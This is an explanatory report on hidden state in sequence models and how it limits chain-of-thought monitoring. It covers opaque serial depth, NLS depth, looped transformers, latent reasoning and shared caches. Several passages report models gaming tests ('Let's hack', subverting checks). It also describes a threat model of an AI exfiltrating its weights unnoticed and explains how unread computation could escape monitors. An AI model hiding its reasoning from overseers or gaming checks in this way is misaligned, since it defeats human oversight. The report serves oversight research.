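# Hidden internal state in sequence models and its effect on interpretability and oversight

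## Where hidden state sits in different sequence models

A sequence model is a program that takes in or produces items in order, usually pieces of text. Many such models have a hidden state, which is a set of numbers carried from one step to the next that never appear in the output. Engineers have built networks with hidden state since the 1980s because it lets a program condense a long input into a small space. Hidden state has lately become an AI safety concern too. Large language models now do much of their long reasoning in written text, which people and other programs can inspect. The same reasoning would be much harder to inspect if a model carried it in vectors (lists of numbers) instead.

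Tracking the running parity of a string of bits, which is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, illustrates the difference. A recurrent network can do this with one hidden bit that starts at 0 and flips only when a 1 comes in. For the string 1 0 1 1, the hidden bit takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1. If the network outputs only its final answer, "odd", nobody outside it sees the earlier values. A language model can do the same task by writing "odd", "odd", "even", "odd", working out each word from the previous one and the next bit in the string. Both procedures take four steps and pass one bit from each step to the next, but the language model passes it through its written output, where anyone can check it.

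### Recurrence and its linear form

Recurrence means feeding a model's own internal result back in as input to a later step of the same computation. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write it as a rule for updating a state. In the usual notation, with an output added, the rule is

$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \quad y_t = g(h_t)$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state and $y_t$ is the visible output. Training determines the function $f$, which is the same at every step. For parity, $f$ is exclusive-or and $g$ copies the bit. Any information about past inputs that the network will use later has to fit into $h_t$, so the network must filter information as it arrives.

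With an arbitrary $f$, a computer cannot begin step $t$ before it has finished step $t-1$, which makes training on long texts slow. Linear recurrent layers get round this with a simpler update:

$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + B_t x_t$

The factor $A_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, and $B_t$ sets how the new input is added. Both may depend on the current input but not on the state. In Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023), $A_t$ consists of decay factors computed from each input, so some inputs preserve the state and others let it fade. The simplest form of linear attention has no decay. Each token (a word or fragment of a word) adds a value vector $v_t$ to the state under a key vector $k_t$, so that $S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$, and later tokens read from the state by multiplying it by a query vector. DeltaNet, a variant, reduces what the state already holds under $k_t$ before writing the new value.

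The linear form can also compute parity. Let $S$ be a single number, and set $A_t = 1 - 2x_t$ and $B_t = 1$. An incoming 0 leaves $S$ unchanged, and an incoming 1 replaces it with $1 - S$, which flips the parity. This update requires a factor of −1, but Mamba's decay factors are all positive. The choice of permitted factors therefore affects what such a layer can compute.

The benefit of linearity shows when two updates follow each other:

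$S_2 = A_2 A_1 S_0 + A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2$

Two neighbouring updates can be merged into one update of the same form, so a computer can merge updates in pairs, then merge the pairs, and cover $n$ steps in about $\log_2 n$ rounds. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that the sequential and parallel calculations are equivalent. Engineers usually run Mamba one token at a time, passing along an opaque state, but a parallel calculation from the visible tokens gives the same output and is only moderately deeper than a transformer's. A hidden state in a running program therefore does not establish that the program is carrying out a long private chain of reasoning, because that depends on which updates $f$ allows.

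### The transformer's forward pass and its cache

Most large language models are transformers. An ordinary transformer is feedforward, meaning that each run, called a forward pass, goes once through a fixed series of layers with no internal loop. The program looks up a vector for each token and sends the vectors through the layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second part that transforms each token's vector separately. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling step uses these scores to pick a token, the program appends it to the text, and the next forward pass begins.

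Attention works with the same three kinds of vector as linear attention, a query, a key and a value for each token, but it keeps the keys and values apart where linear attention adds them together. The token at position $t$ compares its query with the key of every token up to that point and takes a weighted average of their values,

$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} v_i$

where the weight $a_{t,i}$ is large if query $t$ matches key $i$. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change afterwards, so the program stores them. This store is the KV cache. Counting one key and one value per token in each layer, a 32-layer model that has processed 1,000 tokens holds 64,000 vectors, and the number rises with every further token. The state $S_t$ of a linear recurrent layer stays the same size however long the text becomes.

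A feedforward model can therefore still have internal state. The cache holds numbers that the model carries from step to step but does not output, and nobody can read them directly. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) classes both KV caches and recurrent hidden states as "latent memory". The cache differs from recurrent state in two ways. A program can delete the cache and rebuild it from the visible text with one forward pass, and information in the cache only moves up through the layers. The tenth layer at a new token can use what the ninth layer produced at earlier tokens, but the first layer can use only the tokens themselves.

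A result from a late layer can thus return to the first layer only if the model samples a token expressing it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) bases its case for reading a model's written reasoning on this fact. One of the architectures it analyses has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and internal vectors of 2,048 numbers. A single token carries at most about 17 bits, so the first layer of the next pass receives almost none of the information in the final vector.

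Mozer and colleagues, who favor more recurrence, describe a limit on how transformers track state. If a model updates a state at every token and each version depends on the one before, each version has to be in a higher layer than the last, and eventually the layers run out. Well before that, the state is too high up for lower layers to use. In their example, Fred takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked about footwear, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an answer that assumed a river bank. When then asked whether Fred would find a cash machine at this bank, it answered that this was highly likely. Earlier experiments on the smaller Gemma2-9B suggest how such errors arise. The vector for "bank" mixes both senses in the shallow layers and represents the river sense clearly only in deeper layers, whose output is unavailable to the shallow layers of later tokens.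 Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that newer models make this error much less often, but they regard the limit itself as built into the architecture.

A transformer can partly get around this limit by looking back at earlier tokens. For example, it can compute the parity of a string of $n$ bits in $\log_2 n$ layers, without keeping a running state, by computing the parity of neighbouring pairs in one layer, combining the pairs into fours in the next, and so on. The recurrent networks of the 1990s struggled to retain one early bit across a long gap, but a transformer can easily retrieve the bit from its context.

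### Four places where hidden state can persist

Sequence models can keep internal results outside the ordinary cache in several ways. These methods differ in where they store the state and how long it lasts, though people often call them all "recurrence".

State can persist across tokens. In Mamba, the standard example, each layer passes a fixed-size state from one token to the next throughout the text. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) call this horizontal recurrence in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*. Its use now extends beyond research prototypes. Kimi-K3, a large open-weight language model, uses Gated DeltaNet layers, which work this way, and other developers build hybrid models that mix linear recurrent layers with attention layers. The state normally stays within the same layer as it passes between tokens, so, as in a transformer, only a sampled token carries a result from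 a late layer back to the first layer.

State can also persist across repeated layers. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times for one token, with each run starting from the vector the last one produced. Huginn, which Jonas Geiping and colleagues published in 2025, works this way, and according to press reports, so does OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Once the model samples a token, the loop starts afresh for the next one, and only the cached keys and values remain from the earlier runs. However, Sheffield and colleagues point out that Geiping's paper also proposes sharing the cache between runs at different depths. The late runs for one token can then feed the early runs for the next, so the hidden chain of computation can grow with the length of the text.

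A third possibility is to pass the state, instead of text, from one reasoning step to the next. In COCONUT, a method from researchers at Meta, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of sampling a token, so it can reason for many steps without writing anything. This is called latent reasoning or, informally, "neuralese". Engels and colleagues group COCONUT with looped transformers, since both add computation without adding words. The two differ for oversight, because a looped transformer still writes a token after each set of loops, while COCONUT may write nothing until it answers. Some related methods feed back a weighted blend of several token vectors. Others give the model new tokens that are unrelated to human language. These are hard to classify under any definition, because an observer can see every token without knowing what the tokens mean.

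Finally, state can persist in memory that a system keeps between sessions. An ordinary language model has no such memory. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a user who mentions liking reading in one session and asks two sessions later what they like. The model cannot answer because no state has survived. Deployed assistants usually store memory as text. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when assistants should forget, describes long-term memory as a set of written statements about the user that the system places in the prompt of each new session. It names ChatGPT and Claude as products that extract such memories. A user or auditor can read, correct or delete a written statement.

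RPMem is a design that does without the text. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*, compress each session into a block of numbers $q_t$ of fixed shape and merge it with the accumulated memory $h_{t-1}$ by means of a gate:

$z_t = \sigma([h_{t-1}; q_t] W_g + b_g)$

$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot q_t$

The function $\sigma$ maps each gate value to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. An entry of $z_t$ near 1 preserves the old memory, while an entry near 0 lets the new session overwrite it. The second line resembles Mamba's linear update, but its gate depends on the old state as well as the input, so the rule is a case of the general $f$. Each step of this recurrence covers a whole session. A decoder then turns $h_t$ into small adjustments to the language model's weights, so the memory affects the model's answers without appearing in its prompt. Zhao and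 colleagues want to avoid retrieving and rereading text at every query. They acknowledge that text memory can be inspected and remains useful when a question requires precise evidence and a source.

A system can combine these arrangements, and some designs fall between them. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, writes a block of text by revising all of its tokens together over many rounds. It passes a readable draft from each round to the next, along with a set of vectors that cannot be read directly.

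### Reading a state and understanding what uses it

An observer who correctly reads the parity network's hidden bit at every step knows the current parity, but not how the network computes it. A network that flips a bit and a transformer that merges pairs can both contain a number meaning "odd so far", but they behave differently on long inputs. The bit-flipper can go on indefinitely, while the pair-merger needs more layers each time the string doubles, so the observer has to know which procedure the network uses to predict the failure. Engels and colleagues use the term variable transparency for understanding snapshots of a model's internal state, and algorithmic transparency for being able to reconstruct from them how the model reached its output.

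In one example, DiffusionGemma was asked to continue a number series in which each term depends on the ones before, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs the model wrote the 3, used it to work out the following terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 does not appear in the finished text. It is visible in the drafts, but a reader still has to establish that the later terms depended on it.

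Researchers have two simple tools for reading snapshots of a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on a given input. A probe is a small classifier trained to extract one piece of information from the activations. A linear probe computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector and $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels. It takes the model's final step, which turns the last layer's vector into token scores, and applies it to a vector from an earlier layer to list the tokens that vector most resembles. This works only to the extent that earlier layers encode information in the same way as the last one, and it can only return tokens.

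Probes on a recurrent model's hidden state can succeed by reading information that was already in the input. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained linear probes at every loop of a small looped transformer with 2.3 million parameters, on a task whose input leaked information about the reward. The probes scored a perfect 1.0, where chance is 0.5, but so did probes on the model before reward training and probes that saw only the input vectors. A single bit recording whether the leak was present scored 0.99. The probes' success was therefore no evidence about what the loop did with the information, and a probe result on hidden state means little without a control on the input.

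Overseers can also read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes for itself while working towards an answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second model checks that text for signs of misconduct or error. The great advantage of this text is that its words mostly mean what they appear to mean, because the model first learned to predict text that people had written. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that, since models imitate written human reasoning, the text often sets out the steps of an argument. It can therefore explain the model's procedure, which a legible snapshot of some other kind might not. They expect the advantage to weaken if developers greatly expand the training that rewards a chain of thought for being useful, regardless of whether it is readable.

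Monitorability is the measure of how well such reading works. In the definition of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a set of intermediate results is monitorable for some condition if an observer who has the input and those results can judge whether the condition holds of the final response. The definition is relative to a question, so a model may be monitorable for cheating on a test and not for flattery. A group at OpenAI proposed three kinds of test in 2025:

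- An intervention test changes something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and checks whether a monitor can detect its influence in the reasoning.
- A process test uses problems with a known set of solution paths and checks whether the monitor can tell which path the model took.
- An outcome-property test looks for a known feature of the result. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code passes all the checks anyway, the model must have subverted the checks, and the monitor should find signs of this.

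A chain of thought is an incomplete record of a model's computation, and none of these tests assumes otherwise. In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the journalist Hashim (2026) compares it to notes that a model writes to itself, which are useful to a reader but don't fully record what happens inside. Every forward pass does some work that isn't written out in words. Theorists use the term "opaque serial depth" for how much of this work can fit between two readable points.

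A model's written thoughts may also fail to determine what it does next. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Thinking to choose a number from 1 to 100 and to answer guesses with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". It settled on 42 in its written thoughts. It correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60, but then answered "lower" again when the next guess was 42. One transcript doesn't show how common this is, but a monitor that relied on the written number would have predicted the wrong answer.

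The parity network is easy to oversee. An observer can read its one hidden bit, and a designer can replace that bit with text by having the network write one extra word for each bit of input. For large language models, researchers need to find out whether hidden state is harder to read than the internal numbers of a feedforward transformer, whose cache is also illegible. They also need to find out whether developers can remove hidden state from a capable system, or force the information it carries through text, and if so, how much accuracy and speed would be lost and how much money it would cost.

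## Theory of how much computation can go unread

Ordinary transformers seem to limit how much computation can happen between readable points, so a model that needs to reason for a long time has to write some of its reasoning down. Researchers have expressed this limit as a number that anyone can calculate from a model's design.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, gave the argument its best-known form. The paper has about forty authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Premise by premise, the argument runs:

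1. The most severe harms an AI system could cause, such as copying its own weights out of a company unnoticed, require extended planning.
2. Extended planning is serial. Later steps use the results of earlier ones, so the system needs a working memory to hold those results.
3. Within a transformer, results move only upwards, through a fixed number of layers. The only way back down to the first layer is through a written token.
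4. A chain of dependent steps that is too long for the layers must therefore pass through the text.
5. Models use words in their reasoning with roughly the meanings that people give them.
6. So a reader of the chain of thought can understand at least part of the reasoning behind any such harm.

The third and fourth premises follow from the transformer's architecture and hold however a developer trains the model. The fifth is an empirical claim about training. Early training on human text makes it likely, but the architecture doesn't prevent a model from using "good" to mean "bad". The first premise is the least certain. Korbak and colleagues think it likely holds for harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they expect some dangerous actions to need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

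Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion covers only part of the reasoning. A model sabotaging a large program may have to write out pages of reasoning about the code, yet need only a single forward pass to decide where to put the fault. The written part would look harmless. The argument also covers fewer tasks as models get better at reasoning within a pass, because fewer tasks then require written reasoning.

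Models also often write down reasoning that they could have kept internal. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity, and acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the success of chain-of-thought monitoring so far depends on each. The distinction matters for hidden state because a new architecture could remove the necessity, which otherwise persists. The propensity could disappear without any change in architecture, either through training or because a model learns that someone is monitoring it.

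### Counting unread steps with circuits

The argument refers to chains of reasoning that are "sufficiently long", so it needs a measure of length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth, a measure from computational complexity theory. The number of layers is a less precise measure because engineers have no fixed definition of a layer and may or may not count a normalization step as one. Layers also differ in depth, since an attention layer does more sequential work than a simple linear layer.

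A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations, called gates, joined by wires that never form a loop. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, for which the grouping of a longer series doesn't affect the result. The other applies a function to a single number, and the function must be smooth except at the breaks between its pieces. Each gate counts as one step, and the depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If every gate had its own processor, the running time would equal the depth, so depth measures the part of a calculation that extra parallel hardware cannot shorten.

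Adding many numbers takes little depth. Each gate can add only two numbers, but a circuit can add neighbouring pairs at the same time, then add the results in pairs, and repeat until one number remains. The sum of $n$ numbers therefore has depth $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

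- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies the ReLU (1 step), for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1 step), adds them up (2 steps) and applies the ReLU (1 step), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them up (2 steps), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. The network has far more than nine operations, but no path through it is longer than that.

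Many different circuits can compute the same function, so the formal definition takes the shallowest:

$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C} \max_{P \text{ in } C} \text{Length}(P)$

Here $f_\theta$ is the function the network computes, $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute it, and $P$ ranges over the paths in each circuit. The number of gates in $C$ may grow only polynomially with the network's parameter count. Without this limit, a table listing the answer to every input would count as a very shallow circuit. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, but any correct circuit gives an upper bound, such as the 9 above.

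Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth by treating a model's whole response as one large circuit, with a copy of the network for every token. They mark certain nodes as readable, and the opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between readable nodes. In an ordinary transformer, every sampled token is readable, and every path from a late layer back to an early one passes through a token. The opaque serial depth of a long response is therefore the depth of one forward pass at the full length of the text.

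The resulting bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, with $T$ for the number of tokens, are:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6{,}036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8{,}482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens, and each adds 169 to the depth. The other four attend to the whole text and add $151 + 2\log_2 T$ each. The first and last operations of the pass add 48. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the total, so the number of layers largely determines the result. Depth counts steps of arithmetic, and a single layer uses about 170 of them, so a depth of 4,490 does not mean that the model can take 4,490 steps in an argument.

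### How depth grows with the length of the text

The same method shows how depth grows as models and texts get larger. Let $L$ be the number of layers, $D$ the number of entries in each internal vector, $T$ the number of tokens and $T_{cot}$ the number of reasoning steps before the answer. $O(\cdot)$ gives a rate of growth, ignoring constant factors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer reasoning in text | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ |
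| Network with recurrent blocks | $O((L + T)\log D)$ |
| Latent chain of thought | $O(L\,T_{cot}(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Unreadable memory kept between sessions | No bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

A grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer helps explain these results. In a transformer, an unread path can move right to a later token only while it also moves up a layer, so it ends after $L$ layers. Each layer takes about $\log D$ serial operations for sums over the entries of a vector and $\log T$ for attention's sum over tokens. A recurrent block also lets the path move right within a layer, so it can make $L$ moves up and $T$ moves right. A latent chain of thought feeds the final vector back in at the bottom, so the path can climb all $L$ layers again at every reasoning step. With 60 layers and 10,000 tokens or reasoning steps, an unread path can have up to 60 moves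 in the transformer, 10,060 in the recurrent network and 600,000 in the latent reasoner.

Memory between sessions removes the limit on depth if nobody can read it. Each session can read a stored vector, process it further and write it back for the next session. RPMem, which compresses each session into a block of numbers, has this structure. An auditor could still bound the depth by counting how many times the system has written to memory, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect such a bound to be too high to be reassuring. Memory kept as readable text does not add to the depth.

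These growth rates matter because, under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, some problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time have no shallow circuit of reasonable size. One of them is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing a series of actions whose results are uncertain. A network of limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in one pass. But this result is about problems that grow without limit, so an overseer can't use it to determine how elaborate a plan a particular 100-layer model could form without writing anything.

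### Why linear recurrence can stay shallow

The bound for recurrent blocks comes from following the network one token at a time. Linear recurrent layers, such as Mamba's, also have a much shallower circuit, since a computer can merge their updates in pairs. Write the update $S \to aS + b$ as the pair $(a, b)$. Applying $(a_1, b_1)$ and then $(a_2, b_2)$ has the same effect as applying

$(a_2 a_1,\; a_2 b_1 + b_2)$

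In the linear version of the parity network, an incoming 1 is the pair $(-1, 1)$ and an incoming 0 is $(1, 0)$. For the string 1 0 1 1, the first two updates merge into $(-1, 1)$ and the last two into $(1, 0)$. Merging those two results gives $(-1, 1)$, which changes the starting state from 0 to 1, meaning "odd". This takes two rounds of merging, while the step-by-step method takes four steps. An algorithm called a parallel scan organizes the merging so that it also produces the state after every token. It needs about $\log_2 T$ rounds for $T$ tokens, or about 20 for a million tokens.

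The method depends on the merged update being no larger than the ones that went into it. Any two updates, linear or not, can be applied in sequence, but for an arbitrary rule $f$ the only general way to describe their combined effect is a table that gives the final state for every starting state. This table has two rows for a one-bit hidden state and more than $10^{27}$ for a 90-bit one. The limit on circuit size rules out such tables, so a nonlinear recurrent network generally has to be computed step by step. Linear layers also have the advantage that their factors depend on the input and not on the state, so a computer can calculate all the factors in a layer at once and then scan. A stack of $L$ such layers needs about $L \log T$ rounds of merging, so its depth does not grow in proportion to $T$.

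Merging the updates in a different order slightly changes the rounding. Sheffield and colleagues allow this in their definition of depth, so Mamba's depth is that of the shallower circuit. This does not make its state any easier to read.

DeltaNet layers add slightly more depth than Mamba layers. Their factor is a matrix, so merging two updates means multiplying two matrices, and each entry of the product is a sum that itself takes logarithmic depth. Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting overhead polylogarithmic (a power of a logarithm). They find that Kimi K3, which uses a variant called Kimi Delta Attention, is significantly deeper per layer than standard transformers. They consider this somewhat concerning, but probably less so than if its developers had reached the same depth by stacking more layers. That ranking makes sense because the extra depth in Kimi K3 comes from combining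 updates of a fixed form, while every extra layer can apply a new learned transformation.

### NLS depth

Any figure for opaque depth depends on which nodes count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this to the user. Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, have proposed a fixed rule, and they call the resulting measure NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

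- **Training on human material.** The model first learned to produce outputs at that point by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- **No new outputs.** The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from this early training, apart from a few markers with a known purpose. This excludes vectors, blends of tokens and newly invented tokens.
- **No change of use.** Developers have not modified the model to treat the tokens as some other type of data, for example as a code for its own activations.

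Sheffield and colleagues also note that these conditions rule out sending gradients back through the readable point during training. Gradients determine how training changes the numbers in each part of a network. If they passed through the tokens, training could reshape the tokens into whatever was most useful to the next layer, whether or not it meant anything to a person.

A developer can apply the rule before training starts, because it depends only on the architecture, the training recipe and the way the model will run. But the rule doesn't account for the text the model actually produces. A chain of thought still counts as readable if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish, or if developers have trained the model to do in one forward pass what it would otherwise write out in several steps. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately and recommend measuring monitorability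 as well.

Sheffield and colleagues also change the gates. A gate may be any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one, and a circuit may have up to $10^{26}$ gates. One gate can now do several operations that previously took one gate each, and two 16-bit activations fit into a single 32-bit number. They also run some normalization steps in parallel with the main calculation. As a result, their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, compared with 4,490 from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Both figures describe the same model, so a depth figure means little except in comparison with others calculated by the same method.

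For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, internal vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, the measure comes to roughly

$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$

Most of this comes from sums within each layer. Three are over the $d$ entries of a vector, and a fourth is over the wider vector inside the layer's second part, which usually has about $4d$ entries. Comparing a query with a key takes a sum over about 128 entries, and attention's weighted average is a sum over up to $S$ tokens. The 17 covers the parts that do not depend on $d$ or $S$. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976, close to the detailed figure of 1,954.

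Take a model with $d = 8{,}192 = 2^{13}$ and a text of $S = 2^{20}$ tokens, or about a million. Each layer contributes $4 \times 13 + 20 + 17 = 89$. Three designs built from such layers compare as follows:

| Design | Calculation | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, reasoning in text | $100 \times 89$ | 8,900 |
| 60 layers, looped three times per token | $180 \times 89$ | 16,020 |
| 100 layers, 1,000 latent reasoning steps | $1{,}000 \times 8{,}900$ | 8,900,000 |

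The first model's depth stays at 8,900 however much it writes within that length, even if it summarizes its own notes in text or exchanges written messages with other models. The looped model is 1.8 times as deep, which is still within the range of current open-weight models that reason in text, none of which exceeds 17,000. The latent reasoner is more than 500 times as deep as that maximum.

Ordinary scaling would take a very long time to close a gap of this size. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth in open-weight models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If training compute continues to grow fivefold a year, they estimate that depth will grow about 1.22-fold a year, doubling every three to four years. At that rate, it would take about three years for depth to grow from 100 layers to the 180 that the 60-layer model reaches when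 looped three times. For the same reason, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* suggests outside reviews when a new architecture raises depth significantly.

### What a depth figure can hide

A high depth shows that a model has room for long unread reasoning, but not that it does any. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have written a program that calculates bounds on depth in a few seconds from the architecture alone, so a network with random weights gets the same result as a trained one. A low depth is better evidence, because it rules out any longer chain of unread reasoning. However, nobody has worked out how much depth a given kind of plan requires, so an overseer cannot yet use a depth of 8,900 to list what a model is unable to do without being read.

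The result can depend heavily on which reasoning steps count as readable. Methods that feed back a weighted blend of several token vectors are a disputed case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count their steps as readable, because the blends consist of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. They add that, in one study of the method, only a few of the possible lines of reasoning mattered in practice. Sheffield and colleagues count the steps as unreadable, because such blends do not appear in the model's early training and have no clear counterpart in language. For 1,000 steps of the 100-layer model, the result is 8,900 if the steps count as readable and 8.9 million if they do not.

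To help settle such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing a model's intermediate text with a paraphrase that means the same to a person. If the model then does worse, it was probably relying on something a person would not see, although unfamiliar wording alone can also cause a drop. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring this test but decided against it because nobody can run it until the model exists. Their rule also separates diffusion models that most readers would group together. Those that pass only text drafts from round to round get a low depth, while DiffusionGemma gets a high one because it also passes vectors. Yet Sheffield and colleagues suspect that even text-only drafts will be harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought.

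Depth also doesn't measure how much work each step does. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight transformer, has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers twice runs the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers. Each run adds 100 to the depth, so together they add $61 \times 2 \times 100 = 12{,}200$. But each run takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could hardly hide any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this result a flaw in their definition. Without these runs, the longest path is 25% shorter, a reduction of less than 12,200 because a different path through the layers becomes the longest.

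Larger gates would fix this case. A gate with two 256-bit inputs could take in all 16 numbers and do the whole run in one step. But a model that rescaled a bigger table would cause the same problem, and larger gates would require other changes to the definition. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a better measure might weight each path by the amount of computation along it. They also point out that the distortion is small compared with the jump that latent reasoning would cause.

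Comparisons of depth between designs also need to account for the number of layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Their program calculated a depth of 4,096 for this model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has about the same number of active parameters. They conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably have lower depth. But the first model has 28 layers and Gemma has 48. Scaling Gemma's figure down to 28 layers gives about 6,600, so the layer count alone accounts for more than half of the difference. They also ran the first model on 512 tokens and Gemma on about 128,000, but text length matters much less, since shortening Gemma's text to 512 tokens lowers the hand-calculated bound by only 128. The remaining gap could come from the first model's experts or narrower vectors, or from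 Gemma's additional normalization steps. A fair test would compare two models with the same number of layers.

Finally, depth does not measure work done in parallel. Suppose many models that already reason in vectors begin exchanging vectors instead of text. The longest unread path might hardly change, but far more computation would go unread. Sheffield and colleagues propose a second measure for such cases, the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

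### Shared caches in looped transformers

People who consider looped transformers fairly safe argue that the extra depth is confined to each token. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* says that the loops repeat computation for a single token and pass nothing between tokens beyond what an ordinary transformer does.

In September 2026, the LessWrong user MBaert objected in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* that this bound on depth depends on how the model stores its keys and values. A looped transformer can save memory by reusing the same cache slots for different loops. In MBaert's example, the model loops up to ten times but has only five slots, so the sixth loop overwrites what the first loop stored. At the next token, the first loop reads the results of the previous token's sixth loop from that slot. The computation can then continue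 for another five loops and pass its results on in the same way.

Each token therefore lengthens the unread chain by about five loops. After 1,000 tokens, the chain could be about 5,000 loops long, although no single token has gone through more than ten. The model still has to produce tokens to extend the chain, but they could be meaningless filler. The third premise of the necessity argument fails in such a model, because late results can reach early computation without passing through text. Huginn's developers describe this effect in a passage that MBaert quotes.

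Redwood Research has since accepted the point. In the version of the NLS depth proposal posted on 10 September 2026, Sheffield and colleagues said only that looping a whole forward pass $k$ times multiplies its depth by $k$. The later paper adds the case of a shared cache and cites MBaert. The definition did not have to change, since it already counts every unread path. But anyone who applies it to a looped model needs to know how the cache works as well as how many times the model loops. OpenAI has said that the depth of GPT-6 Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. MBaert objects that it is unclear from this statement whether the figure covers one token or a whole response.

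## Theory of what recurrent state adds

A depth figure measures how much serial computation a design allows. Complexity theorists have worked out which problems a model can solve within that limit, and they found that how a hidden state is updated matters more than whether a model has one. Mamba's state adds almost nothing to the class of problems a transformer can solve in one pass, while widening the range of a single coefficient in DeltaNet adds substantially to it.

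### Tracking five shuffled objects

The standard test case is a shell game. Five balls, A to E, start in slots 1 to 5. Someone repeatedly swaps the contents of two slots, and the task is to say where the balls end up. The balls can be in $5! = 120$ orders, so a recurrent network needs only seven bits of hidden state. There are ten possible swaps, so a table with $120 \times 10 = 1{,}200$ entries gives the next order for every combination of current order and swap. With that table the network can follow a game of any length.

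Swapping positions 1 and 3 of ABCDE gives CBADE, and then swapping positions 3 and 5 gives CBEDA. Making the same two swaps in the reverse order gives EBADC. A model therefore can't solve the problem by counting how often each swap occurs, though counting the 1s is enough for parity.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that the tracking problem in the shell game also arises in more familiar tasks, such as following Python code that swaps the values of variables, stories in which people trade objects, and chess games that list only the start and end square of each move. Whether a task includes the hard case depends on its wording, and one existing test of entity tracking presents its stories in a form that avoids it.

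The theory compares two classes of problem, TC⁰ and NC¹. TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth, polynomial-size circuits of threshold gates can solve. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least $k$ of them are 1. NC¹ allows only two-input gates, but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved that a transformer's forward pass stays within TC⁰ if its numbers have on the order of $\log n$ bits for a text of $n$ tokens. The shell game is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so a fixed-depth circuit of this kind that solved it at every length would make the two classes equal. Most theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it, so every claim that a transformer "cannot" track the balls depends on this conjecture.

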